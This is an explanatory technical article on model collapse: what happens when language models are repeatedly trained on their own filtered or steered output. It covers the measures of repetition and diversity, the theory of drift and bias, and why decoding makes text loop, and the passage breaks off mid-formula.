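# Repeated self-training on a language model's own filtered output, and how it can end in repetitive text

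## The self-training loop and how its output is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers mostly train such models on text that people wrote, but they can also train a model on its own output. In each round of a self-training loop, the model generates text, a rule selects part of it, and the developers train the model on the selection. The updated model then generates the text for the next round. Some loops barely change the model, some improve it, and others end with the model producing repeated phrases or strings of emoji.

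The harmful outcomes of repeated self-training are often called model collapse, a term that Shumailov and colleagues introduced with the first experiments of this kind. Its meaning varies between papers. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define it as a decline in the performance of generative models as more synthetic data enters their training. That definition covers quite different kinds of damage, so it helps to specify the training procedure and the measures first.

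### How a model writes and learns

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Sampling means drawing one token at random from the next-token distribution, appending it to the text, computing the new distribution and drawing again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

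Two settings reshape the distribution before the draw. The network first produces a raw score $u_i$ for each token $i$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how these scores become probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. If three candidates have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ and rescales them to sum to 1. *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method as nucleus sampling. With $p=0.8$ and temperature 1, the third candidate is dropped and the first two get 0.67 and 0.33.

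Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a comparatively small set of texts. Plain supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to lower $-\sum_t \log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ over those texts, which makes each training token more probable after the tokens before it. This objective doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so a sentence that a model produced under unusual settings counts as much as one written by a person.

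### The loop, step by step

The loop starts from an original model $M_0$ and a set of prompts. Round $r$ then goes as follows:

1. **Sample.** Model $M_{r-1}$ writes texts in response to the prompts, under an intervention. The intervention can be a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), a sampling setting such as a low temperature, or a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations while it writes.
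2. **Filter.** A rule keeps some of the texts and discards the others.
3. **Train.** Fine-tuning on the kept texts, with the intervention switched off, produces $M_r$.
4. **Repeat** with $M_r$ as the writer.

Experiments often leave out the filter or the intervention. They also differ in some less visible choices that matter a good deal.

One difference between self-training loops is whether each round starts from the original model, $M_0$, or continues from the previous round's weights. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) used both types. In its main supervised experiments, every round fine-tuned a fresh copy of $M_0$, so only the newest batch of text passed from one round to the next. Its main experiments with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative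 to the rejected one, continued from the previous round's weights. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from $M_0$. In a continued loop, the weights also carry over between rounds, so a change in them can survive even if the sampled texts hardly show it.

Another choice is what happens to older text. Xie and Hu write the training data of a round as a mixture,

$$\mathcal{D}_r=(1-\lambda_r)\,\mathcal{D}_0+\lambda_r\,p_{\theta_r},$$

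where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the distribution of human text, $p_{\theta_r}$ the distribution of the current model's text, and $\lambda_r$ the synthetic share. A loop that replaces its data trains only on the newest text, so $\lambda_r=1$. A loop that accumulates data keeps the original text and every later batch. If all batches have the same size, the original text still makes up a tenth of the data after nine rounds. The mixture formula fits accumulation only loosely, since the synthetic part then also contains text from the earlier models, which have had fewer rounds in which to change.

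Researchers can also apply the intervention either once or in every round. Roe and colleagues planted a trait such as superstitious optimism by training on a small seed dataset, and from then on sampled with ordinary prompts about work, health and everyday decisions, so whatever happened to the trait afterwards came from the loop itself. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) used the same system prompts in all six rounds, including one that asks for a neutral, encyclopaedic tone. Mitchell kept 40 of every 80 documents and continued from the previous model each time, so each round added the same influence to what the model had already learned.

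A consistent bias repeatedly pushes the model in the same direction. Random drift comes only from training on a finite sample and has no preferred direction. Filters and sampling settings usually stay fixed for the whole loop, so they can introduce a consistent bias even when the experimenter considers them minor implementation details. For example, Xie and Hu note that a low temperature or a very small top-p removes rare continuations from the text used to train the next model.

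### Why anyone runs such a loop

One reason to train a model on its own output is to make a prompted behaviour permanent. Suppose a long system prompt makes a model answer briefly and in plain words. Without further training, the model has to process that prompt with every query. A developer can instead collect answers written under the prompt, delete the prompt from the records and fine-tune the model on what remains. This is usually called context distillation. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the same model as both teacher, with the prompt, and student, without it. According to *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), the model no longer has to reprocess the context, but each new context requires a separate round of optimisation.

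The same recipe works in principle for a steering vector, by sampling with the vector and training without it. But a behaviour produced by a context or a steering vector can also be trained or edited into the weights without using text that the model wrote under the intervention. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has the student write without the context, then moves its next-token probabilities towards those of a teacher that has the context. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) studies steering added to the weights by a direct edit, with no sampled text. Later fine-tuning left the edit in place, but in some runs the behaviour reverted anyway. A developer who has tried to make a behaviour permanent may therefore find that it fades after further training, so they have reason to check it again and may be tempted to run another round.

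Developers also use self-training so that a model can learn from its best answers. A model that solves a problem in two attempts out of ten has already written two correct solutions, and a filter that detects them can select them as training data. Roe and colleagues point out that preference training also uses earlier models, either to write the candidate answers or to rank them. They cite two papers from 2026 in which fine-tuning on a model's own output improved quality under certain conditions. Xie and Hu add that the supply of unused human text is shrinking. Some loops arise without anyone designing them, because model-written text on the web enters the scrapes that developers use to build the next training set.

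### Entropy, perplexity and repeated sequences

Entropy describes how spread out the next-token distribution is at one position:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<t})\log_2 p(v\mid x_{<t})$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one of the four has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.24 bits, and the output is nearly predetermined. Papers usually report the average entropy over all positions in a text.

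Perplexity looks at the tokens that actually stand in the text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 12 means that the scoring model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 12 equally likely tokens. The scoring model may not be the one that wrote the text, so a reader needs to know which model did the scoring to interpret a perplexity figure.

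Distinct-n and rep-n need no model. They count n-grams, the sequences of $n$ neighbouring words or tokens:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of all }n\text{-grams}},\qquad \text{rep-}n=1-\text{distinct-}n$$

"The cat sat" written three times in a row has nine words and seven trigrams: "the cat sat", "cat sat the", "sat the cat", the same three again, and a final "the cat sat". Three of the seven are distinct, so distinct-3 is 3/7, or 0.43, and rep-3 is 0.57. With a hundred copies, distinct-3 falls to 0.01.

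Papers differ in the denominator they use for distinct-n. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), which introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2, divides by the number of tokens. This would give 3/9 for the cat example. *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2018) divides by the number of n-grams, as in the formula above. Distinct-n also falls with length because common phrases recur in any long text, so comparisons are fair only between texts of similar length.

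The 2018 paper pools all generated responses before counting n-grams, so a phrase that occurs once in each of fifty responses lowers the score. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) instead computes rep-n separately for each text and then averages the results, so it doesn't count that phrase as repetition.

### Three ways for the output to go wrong

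A model can write good texts that all resemble each other. For example, ten stories from the same model might all be about lighthouse keepers. A reader who sees only one of them will miss the problem. The usual measure of this similarity is Self-BLEU, which scores the n-gram overlap of each text with all the other generated texts. Higher values mean less variety.

A text can also fall into a loop, where the same token or phrase keeps returning. Welleck and colleagues show loops of varying severity. One continuation lists languages until it reaches "Portuguese" and then writes nothing else. Another repeats a whole sentence about a crash. In a third, an athlete is named to one team after another on slightly different dates, so the sentence structure repeats while some of the words change. The third text has a rep-4 of only 0.277, compared with 0.744 and 0.787 for the other two, although a reader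 would still notice the repetition. With greedy decoding, their ordinarily trained model had an average rep-4 of 0.442, compared with 0.006 for human text.

An incoherent word list is nearly the opposite of a loop, because every phrase is new and the whole makes no sense. Such text scores well on repetition counts. *Diversifying Task-oriented Dialogue Response Generation with Prototype Guided Paraphrasing* (2020) notes that a model choosing words uniformly at random would maximise diversity. Holtzman and colleagues found a less extreme case when they had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 762 million parameters, write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens under each decoding method. Sampling from the full distribution gave a Self-BLEU of 0.28, compared with 0.31 for human text. Only 0.22% of the passages ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% for human text. By both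 measures the model's text was slightly more varied than people's. It was also hard to follow, and one passage about whales included an invented animal, the "umidauda".

### Why a loop can have good perplexity

Low perplexity is considered good because researchers usually compute it on human text, where a low value means that the model predicts people's writing well. When perplexity is computed on the model's own text, a low value can instead mean that the text is repetitive. After "the cat sat" has appeared twenty times, the twenty-first is easy to predict, and each further repetition lowers the perplexity. Greedy text from GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 1.50, compared with 12.38 for human text, and nearly 74% of the greedy passages ended in a repeated phrase. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, and that a much lower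 value is a warning sign.

Perplexity on human text does not reveal repetition either. The ordinarily trained model of Welleck and colleagues had a perplexity of 25.64 on held-out Wikipedia articles, close to the best system of the time. A version they trained to avoid repeats scored slightly worse, at 26.72, but its greedily decoded text had a rep-4 of 0.058, compared with 0.442 for the ordinary model.

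Roe and colleagues deal with the effect by computing perplexity on a short slice of the text while hiding everything before the slice from the scoring model. For a slice of $k$ tokens that begins at position $s$, this gives

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{block}}(s,k)=\Big[\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}p(x_{s+i}\mid x_s,\dots,x_{s+i-1})\Big]^{-1/k}$$

which is the ordinary perplexity formula in product form, except that the context starts at $s$ instead of at the beginning of the text.

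Suppose the scoring model gives each word of "the cat sat" a probability of 0.05 when it first appears and 0.9 every time after that. A hundred copies then have an ordinary perplexity of 1.14. A three-word block from the middle has a block perplexity of 20, because without the earlier copies all three words are new. A thirty-word block already contains ten copies and scores about 1.5, so the block has to be short relative to the repeating phrase. Even a short block helps little against a single emoji repeated hundreds of times. A normal block perplexity also does not prove that there is no loop, since a common phrase looks normal in isolation however often it recurs. Block perplexity keeps earlier repetitions from lowering the score, but rep-n is still needed to detect the loop.

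| Measure | Samples that resemble each other | Loop within one text | Incoherent word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | Partly: a low value makes samples from one prompt alike | Yes, it falls | Usually, it is high |
| Perplexity with full context | No | Only if a very low value counts as a warning | Yes, it is high |
| Block perplexity | No | Only if the looping phrase is itself odd | Yes, it is high |
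| Distinct-n or rep-n within each text | No | Yes | No, the score looks excellent |
| Distinct-n pooled over all texts | Yes | Yes, but it looks the same as resemblance | No |
| Self-BLEU | Yes | Only if several texts share the phrase | No |
| Coherence rating by a person or a judge model | No | Usually | Yes |

Coherence is hard to measure. Holtzman and colleagues hold that statistics cannot measure it properly, so they used human raters. Roe and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, score each answer from 1 to 100.

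The measures can also give conflicting results within a single experiment. Mitchell filtered training documents by the Kontoyiannis entropy rate, an estimate of how little a text repeats itself. After six rounds, rep-4, which measures repetition within a document, was 19% lower than in the unfiltered loop, but Self-BLEU, which measures similarity between documents, was slightly higher (0.086 against 0.075).

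## What theory predicts when a model is refitted to its own samples

Most mathematical studies of self-training loops replace the language model with a simpler one, for which the effect of many rounds can be calculated. The simplest version has one prompt and a fixed list of possible outputs. In each round, the current model draws $N$ independent outputs, and the next model gives each possible output a probability equal to its share of those draws. If an output makes up 30 of 1,000 draws, the next model produces it with probability 0.03. There is no filter or intervention, and each new model is fitted only to the latest draws.

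*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a next-token classifier with separate weights for every context learns exactly these observed shares when it minimises the usual training loss. Real language models are trained with the same loss, but they are neural networks that share weights between contexts.

### Random drift

A single draw misses an output of probability $p$ with probability $1-p$, so all $N$ draws miss it with probability

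$$(1-p)^N.$$

An output with probability $p=0.001$ has a 37% chance of not appearing in $N=1{,}000$ samples, even though the expected number of copies is one. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it never comes back because later models learn only from their predecessors' samples. In the other 63% of cases, its average probability rises to about 0.0016, so its expected probability overall is still 0.001. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, notes that this is the Wright–Fisher process from population genetics, in which rare gene variants disappear from small populations even when they carry no disadvantage.

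Diversity can be defined as the probability that two independent outputs of the model differ, which is $D=1-\sum_i p_i^2$. To see how it changes, imagine drawing two outputs from the new model. Each one copies a randomly chosen sample from the training set. With probability $1/N$ both copy the same sample and therefore agree. Otherwise they copy two separate samples, which the old model drew independently and which differ with probability $D_t$. This gives

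$$\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}\mid D_t]=\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)D_t,$$

where $t$ counts the rounds. With 1,000 samples per round, expected diversity halves only after about 693 rounds. With 10 samples it halves after fewer than seven.

It is hard to say which of these numbers better describes a language model. Seddik and colleagues point out that $N$ is the number of samples for one context, and a dataset with very many contexts contains few examples of each. Their formula therefore predicts fast drift in rare contexts even if the whole dataset is large. A transformer also learns about a context from similar ones, which should slow the drift, but the formula doesn't account for this.

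Drift is much slower when each round replaces only part of the data. According to Riis, a round that replaces a fraction $\alpha$ of the corpus adds $\alpha^2$ times as much variance as one that replaces all of it. Replacing a tenth of the corpus therefore adds a hundredth of the variance, and the retained text can still contain a rare phrase that the new batch missed.

### Absorption into a single output

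If all $N$ samples happen to be the same, the next model and every model after it can produce only that output. The loop can reach such a state from any other state, so with probability 1 it eventually does. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They assume that the sample size stays fixed, that each model fits its data exactly, that each round trains only on the newest data, and that the model can put all its probability on one output. A softmax with finite scores never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so apart from rounding, a real language model can only come close to this state.

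Seddik and colleagues bound the expected number of rounds $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{T}]$ until this happens:

$$1+\frac{D_0}{1-1/k}(N-1)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{T}]\;\le\;1+D_0\,N(N-1),$$

where $k$ is the number of outputs that are possible at the start. With an initial diversity of 0.9 and 1,000 samples per round, the expected time lies somewhere between roughly 900 and 900,000 rounds. Their simulations suggest that it grows about in proportion to $N$, which is much nearer the lower bound.

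They also prove that an output with starting probability $p_i$ has probability $p_i$ of ending up as the only one left, because its expected probability never changes and its actual probability ends at either 0 or 1. In 100 independent runs, an output that started at 60% would be the one left about 60 times, and one that started at 1% about once. So random drift is a poor explanation if several independent runs all end in the same phrase and that phrase was rare at the start.

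These results concern the next token in a single context. If the same thing happened in every context, a model that uses only a few previous tokens would end up in a loop, because there are finitely many contexts and the text would continue exactly as before once it returned to an earlier one. Riis finds a related structure in n-gram models, which predict the next token from the previous $n-1$ tokens. With an infinitely large corpus there is no sampling noise, so a text distribution that the model reproduces exactly stays the same in every round of refitting. All of these stable distributions are mixtures of endlessly repeating sequences, but a typical mixture contains so many sequences of different lengths that the text looks irregular.

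A similar result holds for numerical outputs. Shumailov and colleagues consider a loop that estimates a mean and a variance from a fixed number of samples, draws new samples from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with those values, and repeats. They assume the estimates are unbiased, but the original data need not be Gaussian. With probability 1, the fitted variance shrinks to zero, while the expected squared distance between the fitted and original distributions grows without limit.

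An earlier version of the work, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023), in *The Curse of Recursion*, seems to say the opposite. There, the variance of a sample after $n$ rounds with $M$ samples each is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(X^n)=\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{n}{M}\right),$$

which grows. The two results are compatible because this formula describes the spread across many repetitions of the loop. Each round multiplies the fitted variance by a random factor with mean 1. Suppose for simplicity that the factor is either 0.5 or 1.5. One of each gives 0.75, so over many rounds most runs shrink, while a few very wide ones keep the average constant. The fitted mean also wanders, in a different direction in each run. A typical run ends with a narrow curve in the wrong place. With 1,000 samples per round, its variance halves after about 690 rounds, almost the same as in the discrete case.

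The 2023 paper concludes that the sample size would have to grow faster than linearly with the round number, for example as its square, to keep the expected distance finite. It also simulates the loop for a mixture of two Gaussians, drawing a thousand samples from the model. By round 50 the fit misrepresented the original shape, and by round 2,000 it had almost no variance left.

### Consistent bias

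Random drift takes hundreds of rounds at these sample sizes. A consistent bias can be much faster. Suppose the intervention and the filter together multiply an output's odds, $p/(1-p)$, by the same factor $w$ in every round, and training copies the result perfectly. After $t$ rounds,

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=w^t\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

With $w=1.5$, an output that starts at 1% reaches 37% after 10 rounds and 57% after 12. It gains only about half a percentage point in the first round, so someone who checked only that round might reasonably ignore the increase.

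For comparison, random drift with 1,000 samples per round typically moves an output that starts at 1% up or down by about one percentage point over 10 rounds. Chance still matters for very rare outputs. If an output starts at 0.1% and the same bias favours it, a training set of 1,000 texts has about a 22% chance of missing it in the first round, and the bias can't amplify it after that.

Whatever $w$ is, a filter that keeps a fraction $f$ of the texts can raise the share of any kind of text by at most a factor of $1/f$ per round. Mitchell's filter kept half of the documents, so it could at most double a share. At that maximum rate, an output that starts at 1% needs seven rounds to reach 100%, and one that starts at one in a million needs 20. A token loop that the original model almost never writes therefore needs many rounds, a very selective filter, or an intervention that first makes it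 more common.

Temperature creates a bias without any filter. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, write its effect on a probability vector as

$$p_i\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

If training copies these probabilities perfectly and each round replaces the data, then $t$ rounds at temperature $\tau$ raise the original probabilities to the power $1/\tau^t$. At a temperature of 0.9, a 60/40 choice becomes about 76/24 after 10 rounds and 97/3 after 20. The effect grows as the odds become more uneven, so the first round multiplies them by 1.05 and the twentieth by 1.40. A temperature above 1 makes the odds more even, and at 1.1 the same choice becomes about 54/46 after 10 rounds. This applies to every next-token choice in a language model, so temperatures below 1 lead towards predictable text and temperatures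 above 1 towards random word lists.

Marchi and colleagues prove long-run versions of both results for a loop that accumulates its data, assuming the model can fit the data almost exactly. Below a temperature of 1, one output will most likely dominate eventually. Above 1, some outputs may disappear and the rest become equally likely. At exactly 1 there is no bias, and the random movement can stay limited if the fitting errors are also unbiased.

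These changes happen much more slowly when data accumulates than when each round replaces it. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the accumulated dataset, so the model changes with the logarithm of the dataset's size. In a numerical solution of Marchi and colleagues' equation at a temperature of 0.9, the dataset has to grow about 15,000-fold before a 60/40 choice becomes 76/24, whereas a loop that replaces its data gets there in 10 rounds. Under the theorem, the initial information eventually disappears, but this may take far longer than any developer would run the loop.

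### What filtered loops converge to

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the factor $w$ a precise meaning. In their loop the model produces $K$ candidates, and a user picks one with a probability proportional to $e^{R(x)}$, where $R(x)$ is the score that the user implicitly gives to candidate $x$. The next model trains on the picks. As $K$ becomes very large, one round gives

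$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{R(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}\left[e^{R(y)}\right]}.$$

If one output scores higher than all the others by a fixed amount $\Delta R$, each round multiplies its odds by $w=e^{\Delta R}$ in the limit of many candidates. The effect is weaker with few candidates. When $w=1.5$, the odds of a rare output grow by a factor of only 1.33 per round if users choose among four candidates, and 1.2 if they choose between two.

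After $t$ rounds, the model's probabilities are the original ones multiplied by $e^{tR(x)}$ and rescaled. Ferbach and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which directly trains a model to score well but penalizes it for moving away from the original model, has the same solution when the penalty's weight is $1/t$. Each further round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

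In the long run, all probability moves to the outputs with the highest score, and their proportions relative to each other stay the same. The remaining variety therefore depends on the score. If thousands of different texts tie for the highest score, the model can still write all of them, but if the score slightly favours one repetitive style, only that style remains. The proof assumes a fixed, bounded score, a model that can represent any distribution, and enough data to ignore sampling noise. Without enough data, random drift would also gradually reduce the variety among the tied texts.

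The effect of filtering also depends on how the filter sets its threshold. If each refitted model copies the filtered text perfectly, a fixed pass/fail rule changes the model only once, because every text passes after that. A rule that keeps the best-scoring half of each batch continues to shift the model toward higher-scoring text for as long as the scores differ.

Mixing in text from the original distribution can stop the growth. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model then stays within a bounded distance of the original, although its average score still rises. Suppose that half of every training set comes from the original model and the other half is filtered with $w=1.5$. An output that starts at 1% then settles at about 1.9%. Without the original text, it would reach 37% in 10 rounds and keep growing. With a stronger filter of $w=3$, it rises to 26% even when half of every training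 set is original text.

The score may change, for example if people get used to what the model writes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which preferences change together with the model. This affects where the loop settles, and the paper lists drifting preferences and a collapse of diversity among the risks.

A filter can also simply be wrong. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study this in linear regression, where the model estimates the coefficients $\theta^\star$ of a linear relationship from noisy data. A verifier believes that the coefficients lie within a distance $r$ of some point $\theta_c$, and it accepts a synthetic data point $(x,y)$ if

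$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\|x\|+\sigma_c,$$

where $\sigma_c$ is an allowance for noise. The true coefficients do lie within that distance, but the centre $\theta_c$ may be off.

The simplest case has a single number to estimate. Its true value is 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts samples within 1 of its centre, 0.5. An initial estimate of −1 moves to 0.11 after one round, to 0.39 and 0.47 after the next two, and then approaches 0.5. The first round removes almost all of the error, but later rounds increase it to half its original size. If the verifier accepts samples within 3 of its centre, the first round only moves the estimate to −0.86, but the estimate still eventually approaches 0.5.

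Yi and colleagues prove that, in general, the loop converges to the verifier's centre. The verifier's selectivity affects only the speed. Their verifier passes or fails each sample, but it keeps influencing the fit because the regression model can't reproduce the trimmed samples exactly. Each round fits a new estimate and adds fresh noise, so some samples fail again. Filtering helps at first by removing samples that lie far off, so improvement in the early rounds doesn't show that the filter is unbiased.

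Riis compares two ways of selecting which text to publish when later models learn from it. He calls a body of text shallow if a model with a short memory could reproduce it completely. When agents publish whatever they generate, the corpus becomes shallow, even if they looked several tokens ahead while writing. When publication rewards structure that a short-memory model can't produce, some of that structure remains in the corpus. He proves the second result only for selection rules that change smoothly with the text, which leaves out many hard cut-offs.

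He also ran a small demonstration on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using a trigram model (which predicts each word from the previous two) and 120,000 tokens in each of 10 rounds. Without a filter, rare contexts disappeared and the model fell back on even shorter ones, which made its text more generic. A filter that favoured continuations the model could keep extending seems sensible, and it did preserve longer contexts, but it made the text more repetitive.

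### Learners with preferences of their own

The learner can also introduce a consistent bias. Work on iterated learning models this with a chain of Bayesian learners. Each learner starts with prior probabilities for several hypotheses, updates them on data from the previous learner, draws one hypothesis from the updated probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

If the first learner's hypothesis is drawn from the prior, the next learner's hypothesis also follows the prior, because drawing data from a hypothesis and then drawing a hypothesis given those data leaves the probabilities of the hypotheses unchanged. If every hypothesis can lead to every other one, the distribution of hypotheses approaches the prior from any starting point, and the influence of the original data fades.

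As an example, suppose hypothesis A produces the word "yes" 80% of the time and hypothesis B produces it 20% of the time. Each learner gives A a prior probability of 90% and sees one word from the previous learner. The first learner holds B. If later learners sample a hypothesis from their posterior, the second holds A with a probability of 75% and the third with 87%, and the probability then settles at the prior of 90%. If they instead always choose the most probable hypothesis, every learner after the first holds A, because even a "no" leaves A more probable than B.

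A language model has no explicit prior, so this is only an analogy, but pretraining makes some behaviours much easier to learn than others. In a restarted loop, each round begins from the original model, whose tendencies act somewhat like a prior. The analogy suggests that such a loop would gradually lose an unusual planted trait. In a continued loop, the starting point also changes each round, so the loop has no fixed prior to return to.

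*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, 2025) reaches a compatible result for exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes the Gaussian. The effect of a prior or of regularisation (a penalty that keeps parameters small) becomes negligible in ordinary learning but persists in a closed loop. For example, a penalty that shrinks a parameter by 1% causes a 1% error in ordinary training, but in a closed loop the shrinkage repeats each round, leaving only 37% of the parameter after 100 rounds.

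This kind of bias need not be harmful. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a structured dataset, and contrasts this with model collapse. The analysis covers linear networks and, according to the paper, needs to be extended to nonlinear ones.

### Where the simple formulas fail

A steering vector's effect on the output depends on the context and the current weights, so it doesn't multiply odds by a fixed $w$. After one round of training, the model may already lean towards the steered behaviour. Adding the same vector again could then push it much further, or do very little. Steering can also produce text that the original model would practically never write, which a mild reweighting of its usual outputs can't describe.

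Training also copies imperfectly. The model trains on a limited number of texts for a limited number of steps, and the intervention is off during training. The model may learn only part of the change, or exaggerate it. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish errors from finite samples, errors from a model that is too simple for its data, and errors from the training procedure. A model that is too simple introduces its error once. If a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, the peaks are lost in the first round, but later rounds can reproduce the curve exactly. Errors from the training procedure, such as those caused by a bias in the optimiser, can recur in every round.

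A toy rule helps to see how imperfect copying changes the outcome. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from a theory of neural networks. Let $s(t)$ be the strength of some behaviour after $t$ rounds, and let

$$s(t+1)=a\,s(t)+b.$$

Here $a$ is the fraction of the existing strength that carries over to the next round, and $b$ is what the intervention or the filter adds. If $s$ is the log-odds, the constant reweighting above has $a=1$ and $b=\ln w$, and sampling at temperature $\tau$ has $a=1/\tau$ and $b=0$.

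| $a$ | $b$ | Start | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 | below 0.001 | decays to 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 | plateau at 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | plateau at 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | steady growth |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | accelerating growth |

If $a$ is below 1, a behaviour that someone plants once and never reinforces fades, while a repeated intervention leads to a plateau. That plateau can be harmless or well into the range where the text breaks down. The last three rows look similar after five rounds, with strengths between 4.1 and 6.1, but their long-run outcomes are very different. Someone running a short experiment could therefore easily mistake a plateau for unlimited growth, or the other way round. In a real model, $a$ and $b$ would probably also change as the behaviour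 gets stronger.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, derive a more formal counterpart of $a$ for loops that mix real and synthetic data without a filter. For a single model and a synthetic share $\lambda$, their amplification factor can be written as

$$\beta=\frac{\lambda M}{\alpha-\lambda L\varepsilon}.$$

$M$ measures how strongly a small change in the model affects the next model through the synthetic data. $\alpha$ measures how firmly the real data hold the parameters in place, $L$ is how sensitive that hold is to changes in the data, and $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the model's output and the real data. The formula requires $\alpha>L\varepsilon$. If $\beta$ is below 1, small disturbances near a stable point die out. For a one-parameter model that fits the real data exactly, $\beta$ equals $\lambda$, so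 with half real data a disturbance halves in every round. With only synthetic data, $\beta$ is 1 and disturbances don't shrink, so random drift can build up.

These calculations all treat the model's own text like any other data. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, let the learner be more careful. In their setting, an opponent secretly picks a language and shows the learner valid strings from it, but may also show the learner's own earlier outputs, including wrong ones. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only valid strings it hasn't seen.

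Whether replay hurts depends on what the learner must guarantee. If a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for every possible language, that number is still enough with replay, because the learner can restrict its own outputs at first and later ignore examples that match them. If the required number may depend on the language, replay can make an otherwise solvable problem unsolvable. Racca and colleagues compare their successful strategies to data cleaning and watermarking. Their criterion requires outputs to be valid and new, so a learner could meet it with strings that all resemble each other.

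There is also some evidence against applying these results too directly to large models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no degradation after one round of pretraining on rephrased synthetic text at the scales it considered, but textbook-style synthetic text did show patterns that the collapse literature describes. The kind of synthetic text apparently matters even in the first round, and most of the formulas above have no term for it.

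## Why language models get stuck repeating themselves

The calculations above treat each output as a unit whose probability changes between rounds. A token loop, however, arises within a single text while the weights stay fixed, because every token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next. Most research on these loops uses models trained only once, but it explains where the repetition comes from and how a model could learn it in a later round.

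### Decoding for the most probable text

Holtzman and colleagues traced loops to decoding methods that search for the most probable text, such as greedy decoding and beam search. Beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones, so it usually finds a more probable text than greedy decoding does. When GPT-2 Large used beam search to continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes, it named a Mexican university, then repeated the name over and over.

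Beam search with 16 partial texts ended 29% of passages in a repeated phrase, well below the greedy rate. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 reduced this to 0.66%, and nucleus sampling with $p=0.95$ reduced it to 0.36%, close to the rate in human text. However, sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting at the time, still gave 8.9%, so loops are not limited to greedy decoding and beam search.

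Human text has a much lower probability per token than beam-search text, so a better search for high-probability text wouldn't help. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that human text is less probable because people avoid stating the obvious. Welleck and colleagues instead blame the training objective, arguing that ordinary likelihood training gives too much probability to sequences with repeats and frequent words, and that changing the decoding method doesn't correct this.

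### Words that many others lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, look for the cause in language itself. They simplify the language model to a Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the current one. Let $B_{ij}$ be the probability that word $j$ follows word $i$. The inflow of word $j$ is $\sum_i B_{ij}$, which is high if many words are likely to lead to it. A text soon returns to such a word and can then take the same path again. Their measure of this risk is

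$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k},$$

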